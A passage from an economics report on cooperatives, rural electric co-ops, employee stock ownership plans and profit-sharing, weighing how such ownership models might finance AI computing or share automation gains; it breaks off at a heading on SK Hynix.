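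A simpler method in the same study gives a different result. Across all Italian firms with accounts, cooperatives produced 29.6% less per worker than conventional firms in the same province and industry, while the matched comparison shows no such gap. Selection probably accounts for part of the difference, but the simpler method covers cooperatives of every kind and the matched comparison covers only buyouts, so the large gap may be real for some other kinds of cooperative.

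Even the buyouts don't remove selection completely. Benveniste started with 140 of them and could find no suitable comparison for 47. Workers also chose whether to join, and joining could put their severance pay and unemployment benefits at risk. Employment fell by about 36% in the year after the restructuring, probably because many people decided not to join, and later recovered. Those who stayed may have been the most confident in the business.

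### Knowledge-intensive firms

Businesses that depend on expert staff are a hard test for Hansmann's argument, since their best people can easily leave for higher pay. In *A Real Utopia Under What Conditions?*, Young-Hyman, Magne and Kruse (2022) studied such businesses in France using records that link employees to their employers over time. The records include some firms that switched between cooperative and conventional ownership. The researchers expected workers' control to bring economic benefits in these industries and to limit pay inequality, which tends to be high where firms pay market rates for rare expertise. They found robust support for the economic prediction and moderate support for the inequality prediction.

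In *From Tradeoff to Advantage*, Young-Hyman (2026) draws on this work to argue that democratic governance can, under the right conditions, raise productivity and reduce inequality together. That is encouraging for a cooperative of programmers or consultants, which may own little more than laptops. An AI company also relies on experts, but it needs enormous amounts of computing equipment too.

### Why so few start in capital-heavy industries

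Existing worker cooperatives perform respectably but are very rare. In 2008 France had about 1,900, which employed a little over 40,000 people and made up less than 0.2% of firms with employees. Burdín concludes that a high failure rate can't explain their rarity in Uruguay and that researchers should look at what stops workers from founding and expanding cooperatives.

The difficulty of founding cooperatives may partly explain their low failure rate. If raising money is hard, only the most promising or determined groups manage to start, and their cooperatives should then fail less often than the average new firm. A large number of new cooperatives, founded with easier finance, might not do as well.

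The industries in which cooperatives operate suggest that capital is part of the explanation. In Italy in 1996, cooperatives employed 12.7% of workers in information technology and real estate and 8.8% in transport, but only 1.7% in manufacturing and 0.3% in utilities, according to census figures from Pencavel and colleagues. Their 2.6% share in mining does not fit the pattern perfectly. Other kinds of cooperative can raise capital where workers struggle to, as customer cooperatives have done in rural American electricity supply.

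An established cooperative can pay for equipment from reserves built up over decades, but a new one has none. If 50 founders each put in €6,300, the average stake of a French member, they would have €315,000. That might be enough to open a design office or a small workshop. If each job needed €200,000 of equipment, they would need €10 million, and lenders would have to supply about 97% of it. A conventional founder with the same plan could offer investors voting shares.

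Dow attributes the rarity of cooperatives to differences between labour and capital rather than to bad management by workers. Thousands of investors can pool their money in a single firm, but workers can't spread their labour across many firms, and few have enough wealth to make up for it. If he is right, cooperatives' disadvantage grows as capital intensity rises.

Governments can reduce the gap by investing alongside workers. Under a framework that dates from the Marcora Law of 1985, a state-backed Italian agency can match the money that workers put into a buyout and also lend up to twice that amount. If each worker contributes €20,000, the cooperative can start with €80,000 per worker. Benveniste identified 310 buyouts that received this support between 1986 and 2021. Many of them came in the early years, and new financing paused after a reform in 2001. Even with this support, each worker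 would have to contribute €250,000 to a plant that cost €1 million per worker.

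## Rural electric cooperatives in the United States

America's rural electric cooperatives own about $2.9 million of power plants, lines and other assets per employee. Worker cooperatives seldom enter industries that need so much capital, but electric cooperatives can because their members are their customers.

Households, farms and businesses become members of a rural electric cooperative when they sign up for electricity, and the members elect its board. About 830 distribution cooperatives run the local lines. Groups of them own 60 larger cooperatives that generate power or buy it in bulk. Together they serve 42 million people in 48 states, according to the *Electric Cooperative Fact Sheet* from their trade body, the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA).

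### Public credit

By 1930 almost every American town had electricity, but power companies had left most farms without it because they didn't expect the lines to be profitable. Serving widely spaced customers is still expensive. Cooperatives have about eight customers per mile of line, compared with 32 for other utilities, and collect about $19,000 a year per mile instead of $79,000, according to NRECA's *America's Cooperative Electric Utilities* (2023).

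The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 gave a federal agency $410 million to lend over ten years, roughly $10 billion at today's prices. The agency also drafted model state laws for setting up cooperatives and exempting them from state utility regulation (Smith 2026, *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*). The share of farms with electricity rose from about 3% in 1925 to about 90% by 1950.

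The government lent the cooperatives money on long terms, and members repaid the loans through their electricity bills. It took no shares in them and no part of their profits. It still lends this way. The Federal Financing Bank's *Monthly Activity Report* (2026) lists a $42.1 million advance to Carroll Electric Cooperative in June at 4.9% interest, with the last payment due at the end of 2058. In 2022 Congress added a $9.7 billion programme of grants and loans for cleaner power.

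In 1969 the cooperatives founded their own lender, the National Rural Utilities Cooperative Finance Corporation (CFC), to supplement federal loans. CFC generally requires first claim on the borrower's assets and revenue for long-term loans. It has had few defaults, which its *Summary of Significant Accounting Policies* (2026) attributes largely to people needing electricity even in a recession.

### Assets per employee and per customer

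The table uses NRECA's totals for 2021, when the cooperatives had about 73,000 employees and nearly 22 million customer accounts.

| | Total | Per employee | Per customer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $213 billion | $2.9 million | $9,700 |
| Equity (assets minus debts) | $75 billion | $1.0 million | $3,400 |
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $680,000 | $2,300 |

Rural electric cooperatives have about 300 customers for every employee, so a sum that no worker could afford can be divided into amounts that households can manage, especially when lenders supply most of it. The totals probably count some equity twice, because distribution cooperatives list their stakes in generating cooperatives among their own assets.

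Power generation needs even more capital per worker. East Kentucky Power Cooperative had $4.2 billion of assets and 761 employees at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. That is $5.5 million per employee, or about $7,200 for each of the 586,560 meters that its 16 member cooperatives serve.

### Capital credits

Members of an electric cooperative build up their equity through their bills and not through an entry payment. Their stakes take the form of capital credits. In a hypothetical cooperative with 10,000 members, this works as follows:

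1. The cooperative collects $23 million in a year and spends $21.85 million on power, wages, repairs, interest and depreciation. The remaining $1.15 million, 5% of revenue, is its margin.
2. It allocates the margin according to what each member bought. A household that paid $2,000 gets a credit of $100, and a dairy that paid $40,000 gets $2,000.
3. It keeps the cash and spends it on new lines or on repaying loans. The credits stay on its books as the members' equity and earn no interest.
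4. Perhaps 20 years later, if the board thinks the finances are strong enough, it pays the household its $100. Cooperatives call this retiring the credit.

A payment of $100 in 20 years is worth only $38 today to a household that could have earned 5% a year elsewhere. But the cooperative borrows less in the meantime, which lowers everyone's bills. For a member who stays the full 20 years, the lower bills make up for much of the value lost by waiting, while one who moves after two years has in effect made an interest-free loan to later members. A member's credit also stays at $100 even if the network becomes more valuable.

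Cooperatives return more than $1.3 billion a year to members, or about $60 per account. That is only 1.7% of their equity, but a cooperative with a growing network needs to keep more capital than it pays out.

Boards decide when to pay members their credits, and some members have accused them of holding the money too long. Jim Cooper, then a congressman from Tennessee, made the same complaint in a 2008 law journal article, *Electric Co-Operatives: From New Deal to Bad Deal?* In Texas, members of Pedernales Electric Cooperative sued over its management and unpaid credits, and in a 2008 settlement the cooperative agreed to pay some of the credits. Former members have the most difficulty collecting, because the cooperative has to find them decades after they moved away.

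### Board elections

Members have an equal right to vote, but few use it. More than 70% of cooperatives have turnouts below 10%, according to *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), which campaigns for local ownership. Even at three cooperatives ILSR admires, turnout averaged 4%, 17% and 31% between 2006 and 2011. Smith notes that local elections held in off years usually draw at least 20%. In northern Michigan, turnout is often below 10% even though the boards now decide on supplying data centres, according to Groundwork Center's *Voting has begun for boards of rural electric co-ops*.

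Some election rules help sitting directors. If too few members come to the annual meeting for a valid election, the directors typically stay in office. If the required turnout is very low, a few of their allies can decide the result. A study reported by The Rural Blog (2016) found that many Southern cooperatives gave ordinary members no way to get on the ballot by petition or by nomination at the meeting. Many cooperatives also count one vote per meter, so four people sharing a meter share one vote, while a business with several meters may get several. In 12 Southern states, 93% of directors were white in 2021, compared with 56% of the population.

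Responding to the 2016 study, Jeffrey Connor, then NRECA's interim chief executive, said that cooperatives rely on "open and transparent governance" and on their communities' involvement. NRECA had earlier told the federal government that cooperatives are "inherently self-regulating" because their customers are their owners. Some managers also treat low turnout as a sign that members have confidence in them. According to Southern Changes' *A Question of Power*, the manager of Delta, a Mississippi cooperative that critics accused of shutting out poor Black members, defended its record this way.

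Some members may well not vote because they are content, but that is a poor defence of low turnout where members can't get on the ballot. Low turnout also matters more in cooperatives than in most companies, because states regulate cooperatives lightly on the assumption that members keep the board in check. As of 2020, only seven states could fully regulate how cooperatives serve their members.

Some board elections are contested. In June 2026, six candidates ran for three board seats at New Hampshire Electric Cooperative, and members elected two newcomers and one sitting director (The Laconia Daily Sun, 2026).

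### Prices and service

In 2021, cooperatives charged an average of about 10.7 cents per kilowatt-hour and all other utilities charged 11.2 cents, based on revenue divided by sales in NRECA's figures. The cooperatives' average was lower even though households, which usually pay more per unit than factories, bought 54% of the power cooperatives sold and only 37% of what other utilities sold. However, cooperatives supply a larger share of customers in the South, where power is fairly cheap, and the comparison group includes city-owned utilities as well as investor-owned ones. These averages can't show that cooperative ownership lowers electricity prices, but they give no sign that it raises them much.

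Rural electric cooperatives do well to match other utilities' prices with a quarter as many customers per mile. Federal loans help them do this, as does a tax exemption that a cooperative keeps only if at least 85% of its income comes from members. They also have no outside shareholders to pay.

Cooperatives had the highest average score of any type of electricity supplier in J.D. Power's 2025 survey of residential customers, and they took eight of the top ten places. The survey measures customer satisfaction, not how often the power fails. Smith argues that many members pay too much because unaccountable boards have kept relying on coal when cleaner power would be cheaper. That could be true even of a cooperative with below-average prices.

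### A cooperative that runs an AI service

READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Innsbruck, Austria, owns Transkribus, an AI service that archives, libraries and historians use to turn images of old handwriting into searchable text. In *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (2025), Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, most of whom sit on READ-COOP's board, report finding no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI platform after a year of searching. Their board seats give them an interest in presenting READ-COOP well, but they describe it as an outlier and report its problems.

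As with rural electricity, public money came first. Two research projects developed the technology between 2013 and 2019 with €10.6 million from the European Union. When the funding ended, participants founded the cooperative to keep the service going, and the University of Innsbruck let it use offices and computing equipment while it was getting established.

READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* reports that the cooperative has more than 250 members, both institutions and individuals. A share costs €250. Private members get one vote each, and institutions get one for every four shares, up to five votes. In October 2024 private individuals made up 45% of the 227 members and owned 10% of the shares. If each held a single share, there would be about 1,000 shares, worth €250,000, or about 2% of what the European Union had spent.

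The cooperative earns most of its income from users, who pay to process documents, and from large contracts with archives. It had the equivalent of 21 full-time staff in 2024, after cuts that reduced staff costs from 85% to 70% of turnover. If a full-time post costs €60,000 a year, turnover was about €1.8 million. Members get discounts but no dividends, because the cooperative reinvests its profits.

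The cooperative READ-COOP runs Transkribus, which had 235,000 registered users in October 2024, about 1,000 for every member. Most users therefore don't own the service, whereas nearly all of an electric cooperative's customers are owners. READ-COOP's members take more interest in running it than electricity customers do in running their cooperatives, but attendance at its annual meeting fell from 62% of members in 2020 to 29% in 2025 as the membership grew.

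READ-COOP's members can also supply training data, which electricity customers can't. Dutch archives, including Amsterdam's, supplied 18 million words of transcribed text to train one of the models. READ-COOP processes users' documents on its own servers in Austria, and it adapted its newest recognition engine from one that other researchers had published. But general-purpose AI models are getting better at reading handwriting. If READ-COOP loses customers to them, it can't sell itself to an investor and would have to ask its members for more money.

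### What customer-owned AI computing would take

Suppose a million customers wanted to own a $10 billion computing centre. Each customer's share would be $10,000, about the same as the assets electric cooperatives hold per account. If lenders accepted the same ratio of equity to debt as they do for electric cooperatives, members would need to supply about $3,500 each, and the cooperative could borrow the other $6.5 billion.

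Electricity customers build equity slowly. With a margin of 5%, someone who spends $2,300 a year on power adds $115 a year and needs about 30 years to reach $3,500. At the same margin, someone who pays $20 a month for an AI service would add $12 a year and need almost 300 years. An AI cooperative would have to ask for most of the money at the start, or find members who spend far more than a household does, such as universities, hospitals and public agencies.

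The debt would also be harder to repay. Power lines last for decades, so a lender can wait until 2058 to be repaid. If the cooperative spent most of the $10 billion on chips that became outdated in five years, it would have to repay its loans about as quickly. At 5% interest, repaying $6.5 billion costs about $420 million a year over 30 years, but $1.5 billion a year, or $1,500 per member, over five years. The cooperative would then need to borrow again for new chips.

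Lenders would also worry that a computing cooperative could lose its customers. Most homes are connected to only one company's power line, but an AI customer can switch to a rival in minutes. Members could reassure lenders by signing contracts to buy computing for as long as the loan lasts, as distribution cooperatives do when they buy electricity from the generating cooperatives they own. The government could also guarantee part of the debt, but taxpayers would then bear some of the loss if the chips became obsolete early.

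A national cooperative AI network on the scale of the largest technology companies looks unaffordable. The electric cooperatives took more than 80 years to accumulate $213 billion of assets, about half of what those companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. A shared centre that runs existing models for a group of public institutions would cost much less.

Capital credits would also direct the gains to whoever buys the most computing. A company that replaced its call centre staff with AI would earn large credits, while the former staff would get almost nothing.

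## Employee stock ownership plans in the United States

Unlike members of a cooperative, employees in an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) usually put in no money of their own. Their company pays for the shares out of its profits, with the help of tax breaks.

### How a leveraged ESOP works

Most private companies with an ESOP set it up to buy out an owner who wanted to retire or sell, as Rosen, Nuttall and colleagues explain in *Expanding Employee Ownership* (2025). In a leveraged ESOP, the plan buys the shares with borrowed money. Suppose a company has 100 employees and a payroll of $6 million, and its owner sells all 120,000 shares for $12 million.

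1. The company sets up a trust, and its board appoints a trustee. An independent appraiser estimates what a willing buyer would pay for the business, because the trustee may not pay more than that.
2. A bank lends the company $12 million, and the company lends it to the trust. If the bank won't lend the full amount, the seller often agrees to wait several years for the rest.
3. The trust buys the shares from the owner at $100 each and keeps them in reserve.
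4. Each year for ten years, the company contributes $1.2 million plus interest to the trust. The trust hands the money straight back as a loan repayment, and the company uses it to repay the bank.
5. Each repayment releases a tenth of the shares into employees' accounts, usually in proportion to pay. Someone who earns $60,000 a year, or 1% of the payroll, gets 120 shares. A manager who earns $180,000 gets 360.
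6. Employees gain a permanent right to their shares over a period of up to six years, a process known as vesting. Under the slowest gradual schedule, someone who leaves after four years keeps 60% of her shares, and the rest go to her colleagues.
7. After an employee leaves, the company buys back her shares at their appraised value.

An employee who stays all ten years ends up with 1,200 shares. If the business is still worth $12 million and has repaid the loan, her shares are worth $120,000. The same shares would have been worth very little at the start, when the company owed about as much as the business was worth.

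The $12 million goes to the former owner, so none of it pays for machinery. A trust can instead buy newly issued shares from the company, which leaves the company with cash to invest but dilutes the other owners' stakes.

Suppose the company, just after repaying the loan, buys machines that let 50 people do the work of 100. The 50 who leave have a claim to $6 million, half the value of the business. At Mondragon they would have left the reserves behind, but ESOP participants get the full value of their shares. Appraisers usually base that value on the cash they expect the company to earn, so the price may include some of what the machines will bring in. This weakens the horizon problem, because a worker close to retirement doesn't have to wait for a machine to pay for itself.

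But the company has to find the $6 million just after paying for machines. It can wait up to six years before it starts paying people who leave before retirement, and then spread the payments over five years, so a laid-off worker may wait a decade for the last of her money. Workers who leave in a large layoff keep all their shares, because tax rules normally require full vesting for the people affected when a company dismisses a fifth or more of the plan's participants.

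New employees are in a weaker position once the loan is paid off, because no shares are left in reserve. They depend on the company to put the shares it repurchases from departing employees back into the trust.

### Tax advantages

A company can deduct its contributions to an ESOP from its taxable profit, including the part that repays the principal of a loan used to buy shares. Businesses can normally deduct only the interest on a loan. At the federal rate of 21%, a company would need about $15.2 million of pre-tax profit to buy back $12 million of its shares in the ordinary way, but only $12 million to fund the same purchase through an ESOP.

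Owners who sell shares in a C corporation to an ESOP can also get a tax break. C corporations are the ordinary American form of company and pay tax on their own profits. If the ESOP ends up with at least 30% of the shares, sellers can reinvest the proceeds in the stocks and bonds of American businesses and postpone capital gains tax until they sell those investments. If they die still holding them, income tax may never be due on the gain.

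In an S corporation, the owners pay tax on the profits and the company pays none. An ESOP is exempt from federal tax on its share, so if it owns the whole company, the federal government collects no income tax on the profits until employees receive their money from the plan. Rosen and colleagues call this an "extraordinary tax benefit" and credit it for the large number of private companies wholly owned by ESOPs.

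Other companies and most investment funds can't hold shares in an S corporation, so a business that sold shares to a venture capital fund would lose the S corporation tax exemption. To keep the exemption, it has to grow with loans and its own profits, much as a worker cooperative does, although this is easier because the profits are untaxed.

### Limits on contributions

Each year a company can deduct contributions of up to 25% of the pay of the employees in the plan. A C corporation can generally deduct interest on the ESOP loan in addition to this, but in an S corporation the interest counts towards the limit.

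Contributions to each employee's account are also capped at $72,000 in 2026, counting those from both employer and employee, according to NCEO's *IRS Announces 2026 COLA Plan Limits* (2025). Increases in the value of shares already in the account don't count towards this cap. The plan can take into account only the first $360,000 of anyone's pay. Bondi's *New 2027 IRS Pension Plan Limitations* (2026) reports higher contribution caps for 2027.

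In the example, 25% of payroll is $1.5 million, which covers the yearly loan repayments of $1.2 million if the company is a C corporation. If machines had already cut the workforce to 20 people at the same average pay, payroll would be $1.2 million and the limit $300,000. Repaying $12 million out of contributions would then take 40 years instead of at least eight.

The company can partly get around this problem by repaying the loan with dividends on the trust's shares, since those dividends don't count towards the 25%. A highly profitable company with few employees could therefore still buy out a modest-sized business. The limits matter much more for the largest technology companies. If 5,000 employees each received the maximum of $72,000, the contributions would total $360 million a year, less than 0.1% of the value of a $500 billion company.

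### Who votes the shares

The trust legally owns the shares, and in most private companies the trustee votes them. Employees can direct the votes on a few major decisions, such as a merger or the sale of all the company's assets, but usually not in board elections. The board appoints the trustee, and the trustee elects the board. Rosen and colleagues describe this arrangement as circular. A small minority of private companies let employees vote on everything. In listed companies, employees can direct the votes for all the shares in their accounts.

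Rosen and colleagues defend the private company rules. They argue that employees care more about having a say in their daily work than about board elections, and that companies with full employee voting don't make significantly different decisions. They add that many owners would refuse to sell to an ESOP if employees could vote for policies that put the seller's remaining payments at risk.

This defence is reasonable for ordinary business decisions, but when a company considers closing a plant or replacing half its staff, employees may want one thing as workers and another as shareholders. The trustee has to put their interest as shareholders first. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the benefits a trustee must protect are financial ones, such as retirement income. A trustee who turned down a profitable automation plan to save jobs would therefore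 be in a difficult legal position. At Mondragon, the members could decide for themselves how to balance their interests as workers and as owners.

The trustee must also ensure that the trust doesn't overpay, since any excess goes to the seller out of the employees' future profits. The law has required a fair price since 1974, but regulators have never clearly defined it, according to *The Dawn of an ESOP Renaissance*, a 2026 speech by Bonham, who heads the ESOP Association, a trade body. He says this uncertainty has prevented thousands of sales. A bill to define the standard was awaiting a House vote when he spoke. Clearer rules would probably lead to more ESOPs, but protecting trustees from lawsuits could also make it harder for employees to challenge an inflated price.

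### Who has how much

*Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity* (Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.9 million current employees belonged to an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) in 2022. That was 8.3% of the private-sector workforce, up from 7.2% in 1999. More than four-fifths of these employees worked for listed companies, where employees own only 2 to 3% of the shares on average.

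The table uses 2022 figures from Rosen and colleagues. The averages per participant include former employees who still have accounts.

| | Private companies | Listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 6,016 | 533 |
| Current employees in the plans | 1.9 million | 8.9 million |
| All participants | 2.6 million | 12.3 million |
| Employer's shares | $210 billion | $151 billion |
| All plan assets | $302 billion | $1,517 billion |
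| Employer's shares per participant | $80,000 | $12,000 |
| All assets per participant | $115,000 | $123,000 |

ESOPs at listed and private companies have similar total balances but hold very different assets. At listed companies, the ESOP is usually part of a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees put some of their pay, and the company matches their contributions with shares. Only about a tenth of the money in these plans is in the employer's stock. At private companies it is about 70%, and almost all of it comes from the employer.

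Estimates of the average ESOP balance vary a lot. Rosen and colleagues give about $130,000 for private companies and $121,000 for listed ones. Blasi and Kruse (2025), in *What We Know from Recent Research*, give $164,000 and $134,000. Their figures are higher probably in part because they count fewer of the companies as listed and divide by current employees. Bonham gives more than $230,000 for all ESOPs but doesn't explain how he got it.

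Estimates also differ on how many ESOPs own most of their company. Rosen and colleagues say that a large majority of ESOPs in private companies own the whole company. Blasi and Kruse estimate that about 3,400 of the 5,854 private companies with ESOPs (58%) are majority or wholly ESOP-owned. *Sharing is Caring*, a 2024 study of American manufacturing by Adrianto, Ben-Ner and co-authors, reports that in 70% of ESOPs employees hold only a minority stake in the company. Blasi and Kruse's estimate is probably the best for private companies as a whole, but it relies on an assumed ownership share for each legal type of company.

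Because plans usually allocate shares by pay, they reproduce most of the pay gap between managers and other employees. In the example, the manager's account is worth three times as much as the average worker's. Account size also depends on length of service. Participants who are 55 or older, or who have been with their employer for at least ten years, have about $315,000 on average in their ESOPs, according to a national survey cited by Blasi and Kruse. That average could include many small accounts, and people who changed jobs often or started late have had less time to build up a balance.

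Low-paid participants still seem to do better than they would elsewhere. A 2018 NCEO study, supported by an association of ESOP companies, found that participants earning less than $26,000 a year had more than double the retirement savings of similar workers nationally. Blasi and Kruse also cite federal survey data in which ESOP participants had about twice the retirement wealth of comparable people overall and were wealthier in every tenth of the population. The data showed no sign that they were paid less. These comparisons adjust for earnings and demographics, but people who stay long enough to build up an ESOP account may differ in other ways, such as having steadier careers.

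Women make up about 34% of employees in ESOP companies and Hispanic workers about 14%, compared with 51% and 19% of the US population. A comparison with the US workforce would be fairer and would show a smaller gap for women. ESOPs are also concentrated in industries such as manufacturing and construction, which employ relatively few women.

About 14 million Americans have a stake in their employer through other arrangements, such as stock options and share grants. These stakes are worth about $91,000 on average. Employees of AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly get their shares this way. Unlike ESOPs, these arrangements don't have to include every employee.

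### Does an ESOP raise productivity?

Owning shares gives employees a reason to work harder, but the incentive is weak in all but very small companies. At the 100-person company in the example, an employee whose effort adds $1,000 to the value of the business gains about $10 on her own shares. Advocates answer that employee owners also monitor each other's work, and that people see shares on top of a normal wage as a gift and work harder in return.

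Kurtulus, Freeman and their colleagues tested the effect of ESOPs on productivity at American manufacturing plants, using confidential census data from 2010 and 2015. The data covered 6,200 plants at 1,000 companies with an ESOP and 37,800 plants at companies without one. They measured productivity as the value of a plant's shipments and inventory per hour worked. They estimated that adopting an ESOP raised productivity by 5.6 to 6.7%, after adjusting for capital, materials, number of employees, management practices, unions and location.

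This was the total gain by 2015, according to NCEO's *Research on Federal Datasets Finds Employee Ownership Companies More Productive*. It comes to a little over 1% a year. Plants that adopted an ESOP and also paid group bonuses to ordinary workers gained about 13%.

The fullest public account of the causal method is Optio's *Employee Ownership Lifts Productivity 5.6 to 6.7%, New Census Study Finds* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells services for running share plans. In the Census study, researchers compared each plant with itself over time. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a plant, such as a good location, so the result can't simply mean that ESOP companies own better plants.

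Comparing 2010 with 2015 doesn't separate the effect of ownership from the effects of other things that changed at about the same time. A company has to be doing fairly well before a bank will lend it money for an ESOP, and an owner may choose to sell just as orders are picking up. The comparison also doesn't show whether the adopters were already improving faster than other plants. Only about 600 plants adopted an ESOP in that period, which represents roughly 100 companies if they were spread across companies in the same way as the other ESOP plants.

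The study's second, much larger estimate is that an extra $100,000 of ESOP assets per employee raised productivity by about 26% over the five years. The causation could easily run the other way, because a more productive company has more valuable shares. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each company's ESOP assets from their level in 2008 and 2009 and from its state and industry, and used only the predicted part. This method works only if the old asset values had no other connection with later productivity. But a company with valuable shares in 2008 was probably well run, and many of its advantages would have lasted. The 26% figure therefore deserves much less confidence than the estimate for adoption.

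An earlier meta-analysis by O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016) pooled 102 studies covering 56,984 firms and found a small positive link between employee ownership and performance. The average correlation was about 0.04, so ownership accounted for well under 1% of the differences in performance between firms. This is compatible with the newer result, because productivity varies so widely between plants that a gain of 6% would be hard to notice. Much of the older research covered listed companies, where employees own very little, so it could also have missed a larger effect in private companies.

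ESOPs probably do not make companies less productive, and they could plausibly raise productivity by around 1% a year for a few years. A gain that size would help justify the tax breaks, but it would not be a reason to expect ESOP companies to outgrow their rivals.

### Robots and AI

Bonham presents ESOPs as an answer to AI because they direct the gains from automation to employees. Employees receive all of those gains only if the ESOP owns the whole company, and the argument also depends on employee-owned companies automating.

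Companies with employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) seem at least as willing as others to install robots. Adrianto and Ben-Ner, in *Corporate Governance, Ownership, and the Introduction of New Technology*, studied about 373,000 American manufacturing plants, 31,000 of them in ESOP companies, from 2010 to 2022. By 2022, 1.96% of the ESOP plants and 0.46% of the others counted as robot users. For AI, the figures were 2.35% and 0.54%.

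The researchers inferred adoption from job advertisements, counting a plant as an adopter if ten of its ads for production jobs contained terms such as "robot programming" or "machine learning". A plant that installed robots and trained its existing staff to run them wouldn't count. A plant with few vacancies was also unlikely to qualify. ESOP plants posted about four times as many ads as the others, so part of the raw gap in adoption comes from this measure.

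The fuller comparison adjusted for the number of ads in a plant's first year, its industry and location, whether its owner was a listed company, and whether the plant already used the other technology. After these adjustments, ESOP plants were still about twice as likely to use robots. They were an estimated 40% more likely to use AI, but that difference was no longer statistically significant, and the margin of error ran from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

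Ownership may still affect AI adoption. If ESOPs encourage companies to install robots, and robots lead companies to AI, then adjusting for robots removes part of the effect being measured. The researchers also followed 922 plants whose companies had introduced an ESOP. In the following years, adoption rose by 0.6 percentage points more for robots and 0.7 more for AI than at similar plants. Both differences were statistically significant, but 0.7% of 922 is only about six plants. The abstract of *Corporate governance, ownership, and the introduction of new technology* overstates the AI results by reporting significantly greater adoption of both robots and AI.

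The abstract attributes these results to employee owners welcoming automation for its financial returns and having the power to protect their jobs. Plants with more ESOP assets per participant did adopt both technologies more often. But in most private ESOP companies, managers choose the equipment and employees have no vote on the board, so the adoption figures can't show what employees wanted. Plants with larger accounts may also just belong to richer companies.

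An earlier study of robots, *Are Employee-Owned Firms Luddites?* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2024), found that in conventional companies, unionised plants were less likely than non-union plants to adopt robots, but this was not the case in ESOP companies. Plants where a union had negotiated the ESOP were more likely to adopt robots than other ESOP plants, but this difference was not significant in the later robot data.

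It is much less clear what happened to jobs afterwards. In the later study, plants that adopted robots or AI increased their job ads more if they were in ESOP companies. In the earlier one, Adrianto and colleagues adjusted for plant size and found that conventional companies increased their hiring more. Job ads are also a poor measure of employment, since a company can advertise because it is growing or because people keep leaving.

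Adrianto and Ben-Ner had actual employment figures for only 36 ESOP plants that adopted robots and 40 that adopted AI, which they compared with ESOP plants that hadn't adopted the technology. Robot adopters, which started with an average of 641 jobs, had about 25 fewer than expected, but the result was also consistent with a loss of about 160 or a gain of more than 110. AI adopters gained 237 jobs on average, though the increase wasn't statistically significant in percentage terms. The researchers didn't compare these plants with conventional companies, so the figures can't show whether ESOPs protect workers when employers adopt robots or AI.

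Layoff surveys are more favourable to ESOPs. According to Blasi and Kruse, 0% of ESOP employees and 6% of other employees reported being laid off in the previous year. Some ESOP companies certainly lay people off, so the zero reflects a small sample. The surveys covered 2013, 2017 and 2021, before recent AI systems were in wide use.

### United Airlines, 1994 to 2002

United Airlines was one of the largest ESOP companies in American history. In 1994 its pilots, machinists and salaried staff took 55% of the company in exchange for cuts in pay and benefits worth nearly $5 billion over about six years. Pilots gave up about 15% of their pay. The flight attendants' union refused to take part.

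United's employees owned most of the company but didn't control it. They had three of the 12 board seats, one each for the pilots, the machinists and the salaried staff. The union directors could block some major transactions, but senior managers ran the airline, so each side could frustrate the other. The employees were also divided. Pilots and mechanics bargained separately over pay, and the flight attendants, unlike the colleagues they worked alongside, owned no shares. Hansmann's argument that workers with different interests are hard to govern together fits United well.

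The plan looked successful at first, as the airline made record profits and its shares rose to about $100 in 1997. But the last allocation of shares came in 2000. That summer the pilots refused overtime during contract negotiations, and United cancelled thousands of flights. The pilots won immediate raises of more than 20%. For most of them, the higher wage was worth far more than any loss on their shares, which is consistent with the free-rider argument.

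United lost $2.1 billion in 2001, when a recession and the September 11 attacks cut demand for air travel. The unions forced out the chief executive that autumn. When the company filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, employees' shares that had once been worth $100 each were worth about $1.

The plan's trustee, State Street, did not begin selling the shares until September 2002. Employees sued, arguing that it should have sold much earlier, but a federal appeals court ruled for State Street in 2006. By then thousands of employees had lost their jobs, and those who remained had taken new pay cuts. United had also stopped funding its traditional pension plans, and the federal pension insurer took them over but did not cover all the promised benefits.

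Employee ownership was not the main cause of United's bankruptcy. US Airways had filed four months earlier, and Delta and Northwest filed in 2005, all without majority employee ownership. But the ESOP didn't prevent labour disputes at United, and it made the bankruptcy much more costly for employees.

### Job and savings in one company

Rosen and colleagues argue that critics overstate this risk, because ESOP companies almost always pay for the shares without cutting wages. If shares come on top of normal pay, an employee who loses them is no worse off than if she had never had them. About 62% of ESOP companies also offer a separate, diversified 401(k), according to Blasi and Kruse. United's employees had paid for their shares with lower wages, so the argument about wages doesn't apply to them.

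Even shares that workers receive for free can put them at risk if they have planned their retirement around them. By law, participants who are at least 55 and have spent ten years in the plan can move up to a quarter of their account into other investments, and later up to half. Younger workers generally have no such right while they stay with the company, and those who leave may have to wait years for their money.

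Automation makes the risk harder to judge because its effect depends on which company automates. If a worker's own company replaces her with a machine and prospers, her shares rise in value and partly compensate her for losing her job. If a rival automates first and her company fails, she loses both her job and her shares, as members of Fagor Electrodomésticos did. She would need shares in the rival to insure herself against that loss.

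Employees who get a profit share in cash, as at some South Korean chipmakers, can invest it in other companies. An ESOP could reduce the risk of holding so much employer stock by letting participants diversify earlier, but selling those shares would reduce employee ownership.

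## South Korea's chipmakers: profit shares for workers, a proposed dividend for citizens

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, supply the data centres that run AI. Forecasts in July 2026 put their combined operating profit (profit before interest and tax) at more than 600 trillion won (about $430 billion) for 2026, up from about 90 trillion won in 2025, according to The Next Web's *South Korea plans a ‘future response fund’* (2026). Workers at both companies have secured a fixed share of operating profit. Politicians have also proposed using the extra tax revenue to pay every citizen a dividend, but nobody has received one yet.

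### SK Hynix: 10% of operating profit

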